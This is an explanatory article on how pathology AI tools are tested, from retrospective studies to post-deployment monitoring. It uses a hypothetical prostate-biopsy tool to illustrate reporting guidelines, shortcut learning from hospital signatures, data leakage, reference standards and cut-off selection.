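# How medical AI is tested, from discovery to routine use, and the standards for each stage

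## The stages of medical AI research and the standards for each

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in past cases to carry out a clinical task, such as finding a tumour in an image or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually test it first on records of past patients, then on current patients, and then in a trial that compares care with and without the software. They keep checking it once hospitals use it every day. Evidence that is enough for one step is not enough for the next, so journals, professional bodies and governments have written separate standards for different parts of the sequence. Pathology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue, is a useful example because it has thousands of published AI studies but relatively few tools in daily use.

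### Slides, scanners and software

When doctors suspect prostate cancer, a urologist uses a needle to take thin cores of tissue from the gland, often about a dozen. Laboratory staff preserve the cores, cut them into very thin slices, mount the slices on glass and stain them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that bring out the cells and the structure of the tissue. A pathologist examines the slides under a microscope and writes a report that largely determines what treatment the patient is offered.

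Some laboratories now scan glass slides to produce whole-slide images, which are high-resolution digital scans of the complete slide. Pathologists can view these images on a screen, and software can analyze the same files. Because the images are too large for most programs to process at once, a typical tool cuts each one into small squares, scores each square for its resemblance to cancer, and combines the scores into one answer for the slide or the patient. Developers train the tool by running it on many slides with known diagnoses and adjusting how it scores them until its answers match those diagnoses.

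The tasks are mostly repetitive. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) gives the examples of searching for cancer that has spread to lymph nodes and for small tumours in prostate biopsies. The evidence is also best for this sort of work. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026) ranks pathology tools by the maturity of their evidence and puts detection and triage at the top, with many tests across several sites and some studies in real use. The evidence for tools that infer a tumour's genetic changes from its appearance comes mostly from past cases.

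### An invented prostate tool and its accuracy

A hypothetical tool takes all the whole-slide images from one patient's prostate biopsies and marks the set as suspicious or not. Its intended use (the stated task, patients, users and setting) is to mark these sets for pathologists in a laboratory where half the patients have cancer.

Researchers score the tool against a reference standard, the best available determination of which patients have cancer, because nobody can know this with certainty. Here it might be the agreed diagnosis of three specialist pathologists who can order extra stains. Pathologists disagree about small or odd-looking glands, so the panel will sometimes be wrong. If it misses a tiny tumour that the tool marks, the study will count the tool's correct finding as a false alarm.

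Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients a test flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free patients it leaves unflagged. The invented tool has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90%. Of 200 patients in its laboratory, 100 have cancer, and the tool flags 96 of them and misses 4. It also flags 10 of the 100 patients without cancer by mistake, so 96 of the 106 flagged sets, or 91%, contain cancer. If both percentages stayed the same in a laboratory where one patient in ten has cancer, the tool would correctly flag 96 of 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 90, so only 52% of the flagged sets would contain cancer.

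A tool usually bases this kind of mark on a number. For example, it might compute a probability of cancer for each patient and mark every set above a cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms, so a sensitivity means little without the specificity at the same cut-off. Researchers often summarize performance across all cut-offs with the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

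Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a 30% probability of cancer, about 30 in 100 have it. If all the tool's probabilities and its cut-off were halved, its sensitivity, specificity and AUC would not change, but a patient given 30% would now have a 60% chance of cancer. This could do a good deal of harm if the tool shows its probabilities to a doctor who is deciding on further tests, though it may do none if the tool only reports "suspicious".

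The invented figures are typical. *Breaking Barriers* (Vigdorovits, Köteles and colleagues, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 94.8% from one validation study of Paige Prostate Detect, a commercial product. For another product, HALO Prostate AI, it reports a sensitivity of 97.1–100% and a specificity of 87.5–97.6% across the test groups. But the Paige figures are per slide, while the invented tool's are per patient. A cancer-free patient with twelve slides gives the software twelve chances to raise a false alarm. If errors were independent, a specificity of 94.8% per slide would leave only 53% of such patients with no marked slide. Real errors cluster, so the drop would be smaller, but readers still need to know what a percentage counts before comparing it with another.

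### How McGenity and Treanor sorted the guidelines

Figures like 96% and 90% normally come from a study of past slides, which is an early stage of testing. *Navigating the reporting guideline environment for computational pathology* (McGenity and Treanor, 2023) derived its stages from a search for reporting guidelines. A reporting guideline is a checklist of the minimum a paper must state about how its authors did a study. CONSORT, the best known of the early guidelines, dates from 1996 and covers clinical trials. Such checklists are needed because nobody can judge or repeat a study if the paper leaves out details such as where the slides came from. Many medical AI papers have such gaps. McGenity and Treanor cite a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues of machine learning on radiology images for COVID-19, which found 320 relevant studies, none of potential clinical use because of flawed methods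 and underlying biases.

The free online library of the EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) contains most reporting guidelines for health research. According to its *what we do and how we are organised*, the network dates from 2008 and brings together researchers, journal editors, peer reviewers, research funders and guideline developers.

McGenity and Treanor searched this library up to 3 August 2022. McGenity screened the records and discussed doubtful ones with Treanor. They included guidelines that applied directly to pathology AI research and to more than one disease or subspecialty, and excluded those about teaching, generic statistics or writing style. They kept 72 of the 530 records. They had chosen their groups beforehand, based on recent reviews of what pathology AI researchers were studying.

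Fifteen of the guidelines concerned literature reviews and research priorities, 14 discovery, 16 clinical trials, 6 implementation and 8 the period after implementation. The other 13 applied at several stages and dealt with such things as interviews, surveys and tissue collections. (The paper's text has 13 for discovery, but its table lists 14, and only 14 brings the total to 72.)

None of the 14 guidelines in the two late groups was specific to AI, whereas the clinical trial group already included CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI. Of the six for implementation, four are about health economics, one is about analysing stakeholders, and one, StaRI, is about implementation studies of any kind. Of the eight for the period after implementation, six help authors write or update clinical practice guidelines, and two are for reports on quality improvement. A laboratory that wanted to publish how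 the hypothetical tool behaved after a change of scanner would have had to rely on general advice on quality-improvement reports.

McGenity and Treanor attribute the shortage to the state of the field, where most papers described new tools in a research setting. This is plausible, since van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, cite a review that found just 45 AI decision-support systems implemented in ten years, compared with more than 15,000 papers on AI in healthcare in 2020 alone. But the search was also bound to find little guidance for this end of the process, because EQUATOR collects guidance on writing papers. Laboratories that check a tool before use and regulators that authorise one work from other documents. The small groups found in 2022 therefore indicate a lack of guidance on *publishing* about AI in use, not necessarily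 a lack of rules for using it.

Since then, the early stages have gained the most new guidelines. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models, were in preparation when McGenity and Treanor searched and have now been published. For the later stages, the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* listed several checklists in August 2026, including SPARK for research on scaling up, SHIME for healthcare impact evaluation and CONSENS for the study of context in implementation research. None of these three is specific to AI. *Implementing digital pathology* (2025) reports that more than 50 diagnostic pathology tools have a CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell in the European Union. Adoption is still limited, and the laboratories it describes blame cost, lack of reimbursement and doubts about reliability.

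### Where other schemes draw the lines

Van der Vegt and colleagues designed SALIENT, a five-stage scheme for hospitals: definition of the problem, retrospective study, silent trial, pilot trial, and large trial or roll-out. A silent trial runs a tool on current cases but keeps its output from the people giving care. SALIENT makes this a separate stage because it tests more than the retrospective study, which covers only the model and a fixed set of data. The silent trial adds the live supply of data, with its delays and missing items, and the pilot adds the screen that staff look at and the routine they work in. McGenity and Treanor's categories don't make these distinctions. They put DECIDE-AI, the guideline for small early clinical evaluations, under clinical trials with the guidelines for large randomised ones.

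SALIENT covers the last stages less well, because it merges the large trial with roll-out and treats routine use as a set of tasks within the other stages. In *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (2023), van der Vegt and colleagues applied SALIENT to 30 papers. Two reported silent trials, four reported pilots and three reported large trials or roll-outs, but eleven reported studies done after deployment, which needed a label outside SALIENT's five stages. These late studies matter because a tool's performance can change once it is used with real patients. The specificity of one of the sepsis tools, from the Mayo Clinic, fell from 96% to 80% after implementation. The same 16-point fall in the invented prostate tool would raise its false alarms from 10 to 26 in every 100 patients without cancer.

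Surgeons already had a staged pathway before AI became a concern. It goes by the name of IDEAL, and it takes a new operation or implant from laboratory tests through small series of patients to a randomised trial and long-term surveillance. *The Clinical Practice Integration of Artificial Intelligence (CPI-AI) framework* (2024) adapts it for orthopaedics:

- Stage 0 is the concept.
- Stage 1 is development of the algorithm.
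- Stage 2a is external validation.
- Stage 2b is prospective assessment, first silent and then live.
- Stage 3 is a randomised trial.
- Stage 4 is implementation and surveillance.

Its running example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken collarbone will fail to heal.

The CPI-AI framework makes external validation a separate stage. External validation tests a tool on data from institutions, scanners or populations that played no part in development, while internal validation uses data from the same source as the training data. McGenity and Treanor's scheme puts both in discovery, so a tool tested only on slides from its home laboratory is at the same stage as one that has succeeded in ten hospitals. To support the separation, the CPI-AI framework cites a sepsis model built into the Epic electronic record system. Hospitals had widely accepted the model, but it missed a significant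 number of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. The framework also lets researchers go back a stage when a tool disappoints. It pairs stages 1 to 3 with reporting guidelines but has none for stage 4, the same gap as in McGenity and Treanor's scheme.

NASA devised technology readiness levels, an engineering scale that runs from basic research at level 1 to a proven system in operation at level 9. Homeyer, Lotz and colleagues (2021) adapted it to pathology in *Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*. In Vigdorovits and colleagues' summary of that version, a prototype with a peer-reviewed evaluation on a limited dataset is at level 3, a clinical prototype that pathologists have evaluated in routine practice is at level 6, and an authorised commercial product is at level 9. The levels therefore measure how finished a product is, and this version ends at about the point where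 a laboratory starts its own work with the tool. Other fields define the levels differently. In *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (2026), a clinical trial is at level 8, and all 46 studies in the review are at levels 3 to 5, most at level 3.

Cai, Meng and colleagues published a scheme specific to pathology in *LabMed Discovery* in 2026 that deals mostly with what happens after the algorithm works. They presented it as an account of the "adoption paradox", their term for the mismatch between what algorithms can do and how seldom they enter routine care. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme's three stages as algorithmic capability, system integration and institutional adoption. The scheme has no separate stage for a trial, and neither does *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations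 in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* (Chew and Ngiam, 2026), which distilled 30 earlier frameworks into four stages (design, development, deployment and postdeployment) modelled on ordinary software development.

The stage a tool has reached depends on the scheme used. Suppose the invented tool has just done well on stored slides from a second hospital. For McGenity and Treanor it is still in discovery, and in SALIENT it is at the second of five stages. In the CPI-AI framework it has started stage 2a, though the framework calls for several external validations before a tool moves on. It is no higher than level 5 on the neonatal review's version of the readiness scale, and in Cai and colleagues' model it has shown only algorithmic capability. A developer could truthfully call it "externally validated" or "at the first of three stages", which would give a hospital manager rather different impressions.

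Battiato and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by attaching each stage to a claim. Their pathway runs from tissue to image, model, workflow, decision and outcome, and a study at one stage supports only the claim for that stage. The 96% and 90% are evidence about the model, but they do not establish that pathologists will use the marks safely, that diagnoses will improve, or that patients will live longer. The pathway is a good guard against drawing late-stage conclusions from early-stage results, though Battiato and colleagues acknowledge that it is conceptual and that nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

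### Four things that go by the name of "standard"

People in this field use "standard" for four kinds of document, and a tool can satisfy one while failing another. For example, the developers of the prostate tool could drop from their test every biopsy on which the three specialists disagreed, and say so in their paper.

They have complied with a reporting guideline on that point. The guideline concerns what a paper states. It does not cover the quality of the design or set a minimum sensitivity.

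A risk-of-bias tool is a structured way to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its result. A reviewer using one would mark this study down because the hardest cases are missing, so the true sensitivity is probably below 96%. Reviewers can use QUADAS-3 for studies of diagnostic accuracy and PROBAST+AI for prediction models. In their sepsis review, van der Vegt and colleagues used two others, ROBINS-I for non-randomised studies and RoB 2 for randomised trials, to assess eight papers that reported deaths and covered five groups of algorithms. They judged the risk of bias serious for two groups, moderate for two and moderate to critical for the fifth. A major reason was that hospitals had introduced other measures against sepsis, such as staff training, along with the software, and those measures might have caused any fall in deaths.

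Performance and validation requirements specify how well a tool must perform, on which cases, and who must check it. Examples include BS 30440, a British validation framework for AI in healthcare, and the Digital Pathology Association's 2026 recommendation statement on validating and using AI in clinical laboratories. This category also includes local verification, in which a laboratory checks before routine use that a tool performs as claimed on its own slides and equipment. The prostate tool might well fail this check if the laboratory includes the difficult biopsies that the developers left out.

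The law determines whether a company may sell the tool, and for what purpose. Pathology tools of this kind count as medical devices, so a manufacturer needs clearance or authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, or from a Notified Body (an organisation that assesses devices) in the European Union. Legal permission does not prove clinical utility, meaning that using the tool improves decisions, outcomes or the use of resources. Battiato and colleagues likewise point out that an accredited installation that meets every standard for image files can still give misleading results if its patients differ from those in the validation.

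### Questions, designs and reporting guidelines in 2026

Of the kinds of standard, reporting guidelines match the stages most closely. Frameworks differ on silent trials. SALIENT pairs them with TRIPOD, while the CPI-AI framework places them in the stage it pairs with DECIDE-AI. Since a silent trial measures accuracy and has no users to observe, an accuracy or prediction guideline seems the better fit. Studies of generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a mark or a probability, have their own guidelines, and *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains which to use. For tools like the invented one, the guidelines match McGenity and Treanor's stages, with early testing on current cases separated from the trials, as follows.

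| Stage | Question | Usual study design | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review and priorities | What do earlier studies show, and which clinical need deserves work? | Systematic or scoping review; priority-setting exercise | PRISMA 2020 and its extensions; REPRISE for priority setting |
| Discovery | Does the tool give the right answer on past cases, including cases from elsewhere? | Retrospective study with internal, then external validation | STARD-AI (2025) for diagnostic accuracy; TRIPOD+AI (2024) for prediction models |
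| Early testing on current cases | Does the tool cope with live data, and can staff use it safely? | Silent trial, then a small live pilot | STARD-AI or TRIPOD+AI for the silent trial; DECIDE-AI (2022) for the pilot |
| Clinical trial | Are patients or services better off with the tool than without it? | Randomised trial, usually at several centres | SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the results (both 2020), alongside the 2025 updates of SPIRIT and CONSORT |
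| Implementation | Can a hospital fit the tool into its routine at a cost it can bear? | Implementation study; economic evaluation | StaRI (2017); CHEERS 2022 for economic evaluations |
| Post-implementation | Does the tool still perform, and should clinical guidelines recommend it? | Repeated measurement in use; quality-improvement project | SQUIRE 2.0 for quality improvement; AGREE and RIGHT for clinical practice guidelines |

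## Preparing slides, labels and data splits

Before training a tool, researchers must choose the slides, decide what counts as the right answer for each one, and set some aside for testing. Mistakes at this stage usually make the results look better than they are. The developers of the hypothetical prostate tool could honestly report 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity and still have measured the wrong thing.

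### Choosing the patients

Developers define the intended use first because it determines which images belong in the study. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "target population of images" for every image the tool may meet in its intended use. A test set is a sample from that population. "Sets of prostate biopsies" is too vague a description to sample from. Developers must say whether the tool is for patients who have had radiotherapy or hormone treatment, which change how prostate glands look, and whether it is for slides with pen marks, folds or blurred areas. If they leave these questions until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to exclude difficult slides from the intended use.

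Homeyer and colleagues advise taking every case that several laboratories in different countries received in a set period, such as a year. Existing collections are riskier because their cases were usually chosen for another purpose. Suppose 20 of the 100 cancers in the invented laboratory are tiny, and the tool finds 17 of these and 79 of the 80 larger ones. That gives the sensitivity of 96%. On a teaching collection with no tiny tumours, the sensitivity would be 99%, and a reader could not tell from the figure that the cases were easier.

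### How the laboratory changes the image

The same tissue can produce quite different images depending on how it is prepared and scanned. Laboratory staff put a core in formalin, a fixative that halts decay by linking proteins. If the core is left too long beforehand, or spends too little time in the formalin, the nuclei lose detail. Freezing is quicker but can leave holes where ice crystals formed. A thick section has more overlapping cells and takes up more stain, so its nuclei look darker and more crowded, as they often do in cancer. The colour also depends on the stain's recipe and how long the slide spends in it. Scanners differ in their lamps, lenses, focus and colour settings, and many compress the file by discarding fine detail, which can blur the texture inside a nucleus.

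Pathologists learn to ignore most differences between slides that are unrelated to cancer, but a model uses whatever separates the cancer slides from the others in its training data. For example, developers might collect slides from 100 patients with cancer and 100 without, where 90 of the patients with cancer come from a specialist centre and 90 of those without come from a general hospital. A model that recognised only the hospital would reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and testing the model on more slides from the same two hospitals would not expose it.

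### Evidence that models recognise hospitals

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested how easily a network can learn to identify the hospital that submitted a slide. They used slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals that researchers often use both to train and to test models. The network's average AUC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients, such as age and stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the result.

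Many developers try to remove such differences with stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides towards a common standard. It helped only modestly, and the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 with every method. Howard and colleagues then ran a simulation on slides from a single hospital, adding an artificial stain defect to some and training a network to pick them out. When every target slide had the defect, the AUC was 1.00, and the most effective normalisation method lowered it only to 0.934.

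A model that can recognise a hospital does harm only if it uses that information to answer the medical question. To check whether models do this, Howard and colleagues trained models to predict 58 features, such as mutations, tumour grade and survival, and tested each with two versions of cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat for each part. The standard version allowed slides from one hospital to be in both training and test parts, whereas preserved-site cross-validation kept each hospital's slides together in one part. The AUC was on average 0.069 lower with preserved-site cross-validation. Of the 56 features that the models could predict under the standard version, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 could no longer be detected. The AUC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507,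 about what guessing would give.

Accuracy fell much less for features that pathologists can see. It did not fall for tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and it fell very little for the distinction between the two main types of breast cancer. This is fairly encouraging for tools that look for visible cancer, but the study did not test detection, because every patient had cancer. Some of the lost accuracy may also have reflected real biology. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that keeping hospitals apart can hide a true biological link that exists at only one hospital.

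Newer models have the same weakness. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. A network trained only on non-medical pictures produced features that identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and one trained to classify cancers in TCGA reached over 86%. Many developers now start from foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of slides and adapted to particular tasks. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that simple linear methods could identify the hospital from the output of every foundation model tested. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) suggests that training the model further on matched images that differ in stain or scanner can partly correct this.

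Developers can also check their own data with little effort. Homeyer and colleagues describe removing the informative parts of each image, such as the tumour, and training a simple model on what is left. If the model still does better than chance, it is using something other than the disease to predict the label.

### Deciding the right answer

The cheapest reference standard is one pathologist's opinion. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Colling, Pitman and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating this as the truth, especially for subjective tasks such as Gleason grading, which scores prostate cancer by the pattern of its glands. The best-known figures on disagreement come from breast biopsies. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore and colleagues, 2015) compared the readings of 115 American pathologists with the consensus of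 three experts. The readings matched the consensus 75% of the time overall, including 96% of the time for invasive cancers but only 48% for atypia, in which the cells are abnormal but not cancerous. The three experts, reading separately, were unanimous on only 75% of the cases.

If a tool detects a cancer that the reference standard missed, the detection is counted as a false positive. If a single pathologist overlooks 5 of the 100 cancers in the invented laboratory, even a perfect tool will have a measured specificity of only 95%. Labelling errors can also raise a tool's score. If the same pathologist labels both the training and test slides, the tool can learn that person's habits and score higher by copying them.

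A panel reduces both problems. Homeyer and colleagues recommend several observers from different hospitals, with a consensus meeting if necessary. They want researchers to record any remaining disagreement and account for it when evaluating the tool. They also warn that software that drafts labels for people to correct can introduce its own bias.

Immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to colour particular proteins. In the prostate it can show the basal cells, an outer layer that normal glands have and cancer lacks, so it settles many doubtful cases. But laboratories usually order it only when a pathologist has doubts. Relying on these routine stains therefore makes a study's labels more accurate for the glands that a pathologist questioned, but not for those that everyone missed.

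Patient outcome is the reference standard least dependent on opinion, and Colling and colleagues recommend large cohorts with detailed outcome data where pathologists have no comparable test. Outcome would suit a tool that predicts which cancers will spread, but it would be a poor choice for the invented tool, because many prostate cancers never cause harm and treatment changes the course of others. Using outcomes can also reintroduce the hospital as a confounder, since Howard and colleagues found that three-year survival without progression differed between hospitals for most of the cancers they studied.

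### Including rare and difficult cases

A test set can represent the laboratory's ordinary work and still contain too few unusual cases to judge how well the AI handles them. If a form of prostate cancer accounts for one cancer in 200, a test set with 100 cancers has a 61% chance of containing none. Homeyer and colleagues therefore recommend defining the important subsets in advance, by disease type, patient group and scanner, and collecting enough cases of each to report separate results. Accuracy in a subset can be more than 20% worse than the average, an effect known as hidden stratification. Adding rare cases means the test set no longer matches the laboratory's usual mix, so researchers should keep them out of the overall figure, or at least say how many they added.

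Small subsets also give imprecise results. The invented tool found 17 of 20 tiny tumours, or 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. A developer who wants to claim that the tool works on tiny tumours needs to test it on more of them.

The test set should leave out slides outside the intended use but keep ordinary folds, bubbles and faint stains if they will occur in practice. Homeyer and colleagues allow computer-made images in training but not as a replacement for real ones in testing, because these images simplify the variation the test is supposed to measure. They also advise against using public competition data as a test set, since developers may already have used it, perhaps without knowing. In the studies they looked at, test sets typically contained thousands of slides but covered fewer than five sites and fewer than five types of scanner. Adding another hospital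 would probably improve such a test set more than adding another thousand slides from a hospital already in it.

### Splitting by patient and by site

Developers normally split their data into a training set, a tuning set for choosing settings such as the cut-off, and a test set that they use once at the end. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into the model's development. Pathology is prone to leakage because one patient can supply many slides, and each slide can supply thousands of tiles, the small squares that the software analyses.

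Suppose each patient in the invented study has ten slides, and the developers assign every slide at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. For any test slide, the chance that the patient's other nine slides are all in the test set too is 0.2 to the power 9, or about one in two million. Practically every test slide would therefore share a patient with at least one training slide, and usually a stain batch and scanner too. The two slides would also have the same label, because the tool gives one answer for the whole patient, so the model could do well by recognising patients. Even with only two slides per patient, 80% of the test slides would have the patient's other slide in training.

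Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured the effect on three public collections by training the same networks twice, once with tiles split at random and once with all of a patient's tiles kept together. On a task with eight types of breast tumour, one classifier's test accuracy was 94% with the random split and 64% with the split by patient. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.54, the 41% drop that later papers usually quote. But this was a severe test, with eight tumour types from only 82 patients. Accuracy at sorting normal tissue into 11 organs stayed above 99% with either split, presumably because the organs look so different that the model gained nothing from recognising a donor.

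The size of the error varies just as much in real studies. *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype* describes a lung cancer model whose developers traced their tiles back to the patients and found 67 of 478 patients in both the training and test sets. When they split the data by patient, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.89. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites a reanalysis by Oner and colleagues in which the apparent performance of a prominent lung cancer model collapsed after the same correction. Nobody can tell in advance how large the error will be in a given study, so a small typical effect does not justify leaving the same patients in both sets.

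Bussola and colleagues also used a check that other developers can copy. They gave each patient a random diagnosis, applied it to all of that patient's tiles, and trained the model as usual. With a sound set-up, the model should then score about zero on the correlation coefficient, because the diagnoses are random. A clearly higher score suggests that the model is recognising patients.

Splitting by patient still leaves slides from one hospital on both sides, so splitting by site is better where the data allow it. Howard and colleagues developed an optimisation method that assigns whole hospitals to the parts while keeping the proportion of each feature as equal as possible. It balanced 32 of their 58 features perfectly and left a meaningful imbalance in seven, all in bowel cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed. The method cannot correct for a badly collected dataset. If one hospital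 supplied nearly all the cancers, a split by site may reveal the shortcut, but to remove it the developers will need hospitals that each supply patients with and without cancer. Success on a hospital held back in this way is also weaker evidence than external validation on a separate collection.

Developers have to split the data early. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* puts the split before cutting tiles, normalising colours, choosing features or tuning. If developers calculate a colour standard from all the slides before splitting them, the test slides influence the training images.

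### What the paper has to state

Most of these steps appear in CLAIM, a 44-item checklist for AI studies in medical imaging. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated it in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* with a panel of doctors, AI scientists, editors and statisticians. They discourage the word "validation" because machine-learning researchers often use it for the tuning data, and they prefer "internal testing" and "external testing". Results on a "validation set" may therefore come from data that the developers used to adjust the model.

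CLAIM covers tissue preparation less well. Its item on image acquisition gives examples from radiology, such as the strength of an X-ray beam. *Biospecimen Reporting for Improved Study Quality (BRISQ)* (Moore, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) fills part of the gap with a checklist for any study that uses human specimens. It sorts its items into three tiers by importance, with the type of fixative in Tier 1 and the time in fixative in Tier 2. But it has no item on staining, section thickness or scanning. An author could follow both checklists fully and never mention the stain, which Howard and colleagues suspect is a main source of hospital signatures. The protocol that Homeyer and colleagues recommend is a better model for pathology because it includes details of how laboratories processed the samples and of all hardware and software versions.

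| Step | Where the checklists ask for it | How a failure shows in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | CLAIM 3, 6 and 7 | The conclusion claims a wider use than the test slides cover |
| Choice of patients | CLAIM 8 and 35 | No dates, no account of exclusions, or only "representative" cases |
| Tissue and scanning | BRISQ Tiers 1 and 2; CLAIM 9 and 13 | No fixative, stain or scanner named, or one scanner for all slides |
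| Reference standard | CLAIM 14 to 18; GRRAS for studies of agreement | "Expert labels" with no number of readers and no measure of agreement |
| Test-set composition | CLAIM 21, 36 and 38 | One overall accuracy, with nothing on small tumours or rare types |
| Data split | CLAIM 19 and 20; STARD-AI on partitioning | Counts of tiles or slides in each part, but not of patients or hospitals |

Papers often leave these items out. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 papers on brain tumours against CLAIM's earlier 42-item version. The average score was 20, and data collection and the reference standard were among the weak points. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging, found no study that described the patients in each part of the data. Tejani and colleagues did not design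 CLAIM as a score, and a high total can still hide an important omission. A paper could satisfy 43 of the 44 items without stating the level at which the parts of the data are separate.

Sometimes the record of which patient each image came from no longer exists. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* used a public set of 1,224 images from 230 patients without patient identifiers, so nobody can split it by patient. More often, researchers have the information but don't report it. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* re-examined a group of published models, and none of the original papers included enough detail to show whether leakage had affected the results.

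## Developing and validating a model on past cases

A paper could report as "accuracy" the percentage from training, tuning, testing or a further test on slides from elsewhere, but only the two tests are much of a guide to how well the tool will work on new patients.

### Training and tuning

A large network has enough weights (adjustable internal numbers) to memorise its training slides, including mislabelled ones, a problem statisticians call overfitting. A high training score therefore shows only that the model can fit those labels. A low score is more useful, because a model that cannot reproduce its training labels is unlikely to do better on new slides.

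Developers compare versions of a model on the tuning set to choose settings such as the size of the tiles, the type of network and when to stop training. Each added comparison makes the best score a little less trustworthy, because luck contributes to it. Suppose the developers of the prostate tool try 34 versions on 50 cancers, and each version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the versions make independent errors, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them finds 49 or more of the cancers. The developers would then record a sensitivity of at least 98% for a version whose true sensitivity is 90%.

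*Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes the PANDA challenge, a public competition to grade prostate biopsies. In it, 1,010 teams submitted 34,262 versions of their algorithms, an average of about 34 per team. Teams could check their work on 393 tuning biopsies, but the organisers ranked them on 545 others that the teams never saw.

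### Setting the cut-off

Developers choose the cut-off above which the prostate tool marks a set of biopsies by listing the sensitivity and specificity at each possible value on the tuning set, then picking the pair that suits the intended use. This choice requires judgement as well as data. If pathologists will read every biopsy with equal care and the tool only decides which patients come first, a false alarm does little harm. If they will spend less time on unmarked sets, a missed cancer matters far more, and the developers should accept more false alarms to avoid it.

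Developers have to fix the cut-off before they open the test set. If they choose it afterwards, they will tend to pick the value that works best for those patients, and the reported figures will be too high. A cut-off that works in one laboratory can also fail in another. If a second laboratory's thicker sections raise every patient's predicted probability by a few points, the tool will still rank the patients in the same order, but more patients without cancer will score above the cut-off.

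### Internal validation and the number of cancers

In internal validation, developers test the finished tool, including its cut-off, on held-back patients from the same hospitals. When data are scarce, they may use cross-validation or bootstrapping instead. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples of patients, with repeats, rebuild the model on each sample, and measure how much less accurate each rebuilt model is on the full dataset than on its own sample. Internal validation shows how much of the training score was memorisation, but it cannot show whether the tool depends on something peculiar to those hospitals, such as how they stain slides.

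The study also needs to include enough cancers to estimate sensitivity precisely. If the hypothetical tool finds 48 of 50 cancers, its sensitivity is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99%. A laboratory using the tool could therefore expect it to miss anywhere from roughly 10 to 130 of every 1,000 cancers. If the tool finds 480 of 500, the interval narrows to 94% to 97%.

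Sensitivity is estimated only from the cancers, so adding slides without cancer does not make it more precise. A test set of 10,000 slides with 50 cancers still gives a wide interval, and a laboratory where one patient in ten has cancer would need about 5,000 consecutive patients to collect 500 cancers. Ten slides from one patient do not count as ten cancers, because a tool that misreads one of them will probably misread others. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for prediction models, requires researchers to explain how they arrived at the study size and justify it, separately for development and evaluation. The interval reflects only chance in which patients entered the study, so it does not account for wrong labels or missing difficult cases.

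### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

The AUC summarises performance over every cut-off. To calculate it, researchers plot the sensitivity at each cut-off against the share of cancer-free patients flagged at that cut-off, then measure the area under the resulting curve. The invented tool's 96% and 90% give one point on its curve. If a higher score always means a higher chance of cancer, the area must be at least 0.93, the average of the two figures.

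The AUC is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on a chosen cut-off. But a laboratory will use the tool at a single cut-off, and the AUC cannot show whether that cut-off is a good one. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (Collins, 2025) cites an analysis of 306,888 AUC values from about 97,000 abstracts, which found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. This suggests that some researchers rework an analysis until the AUC passes the next round number.

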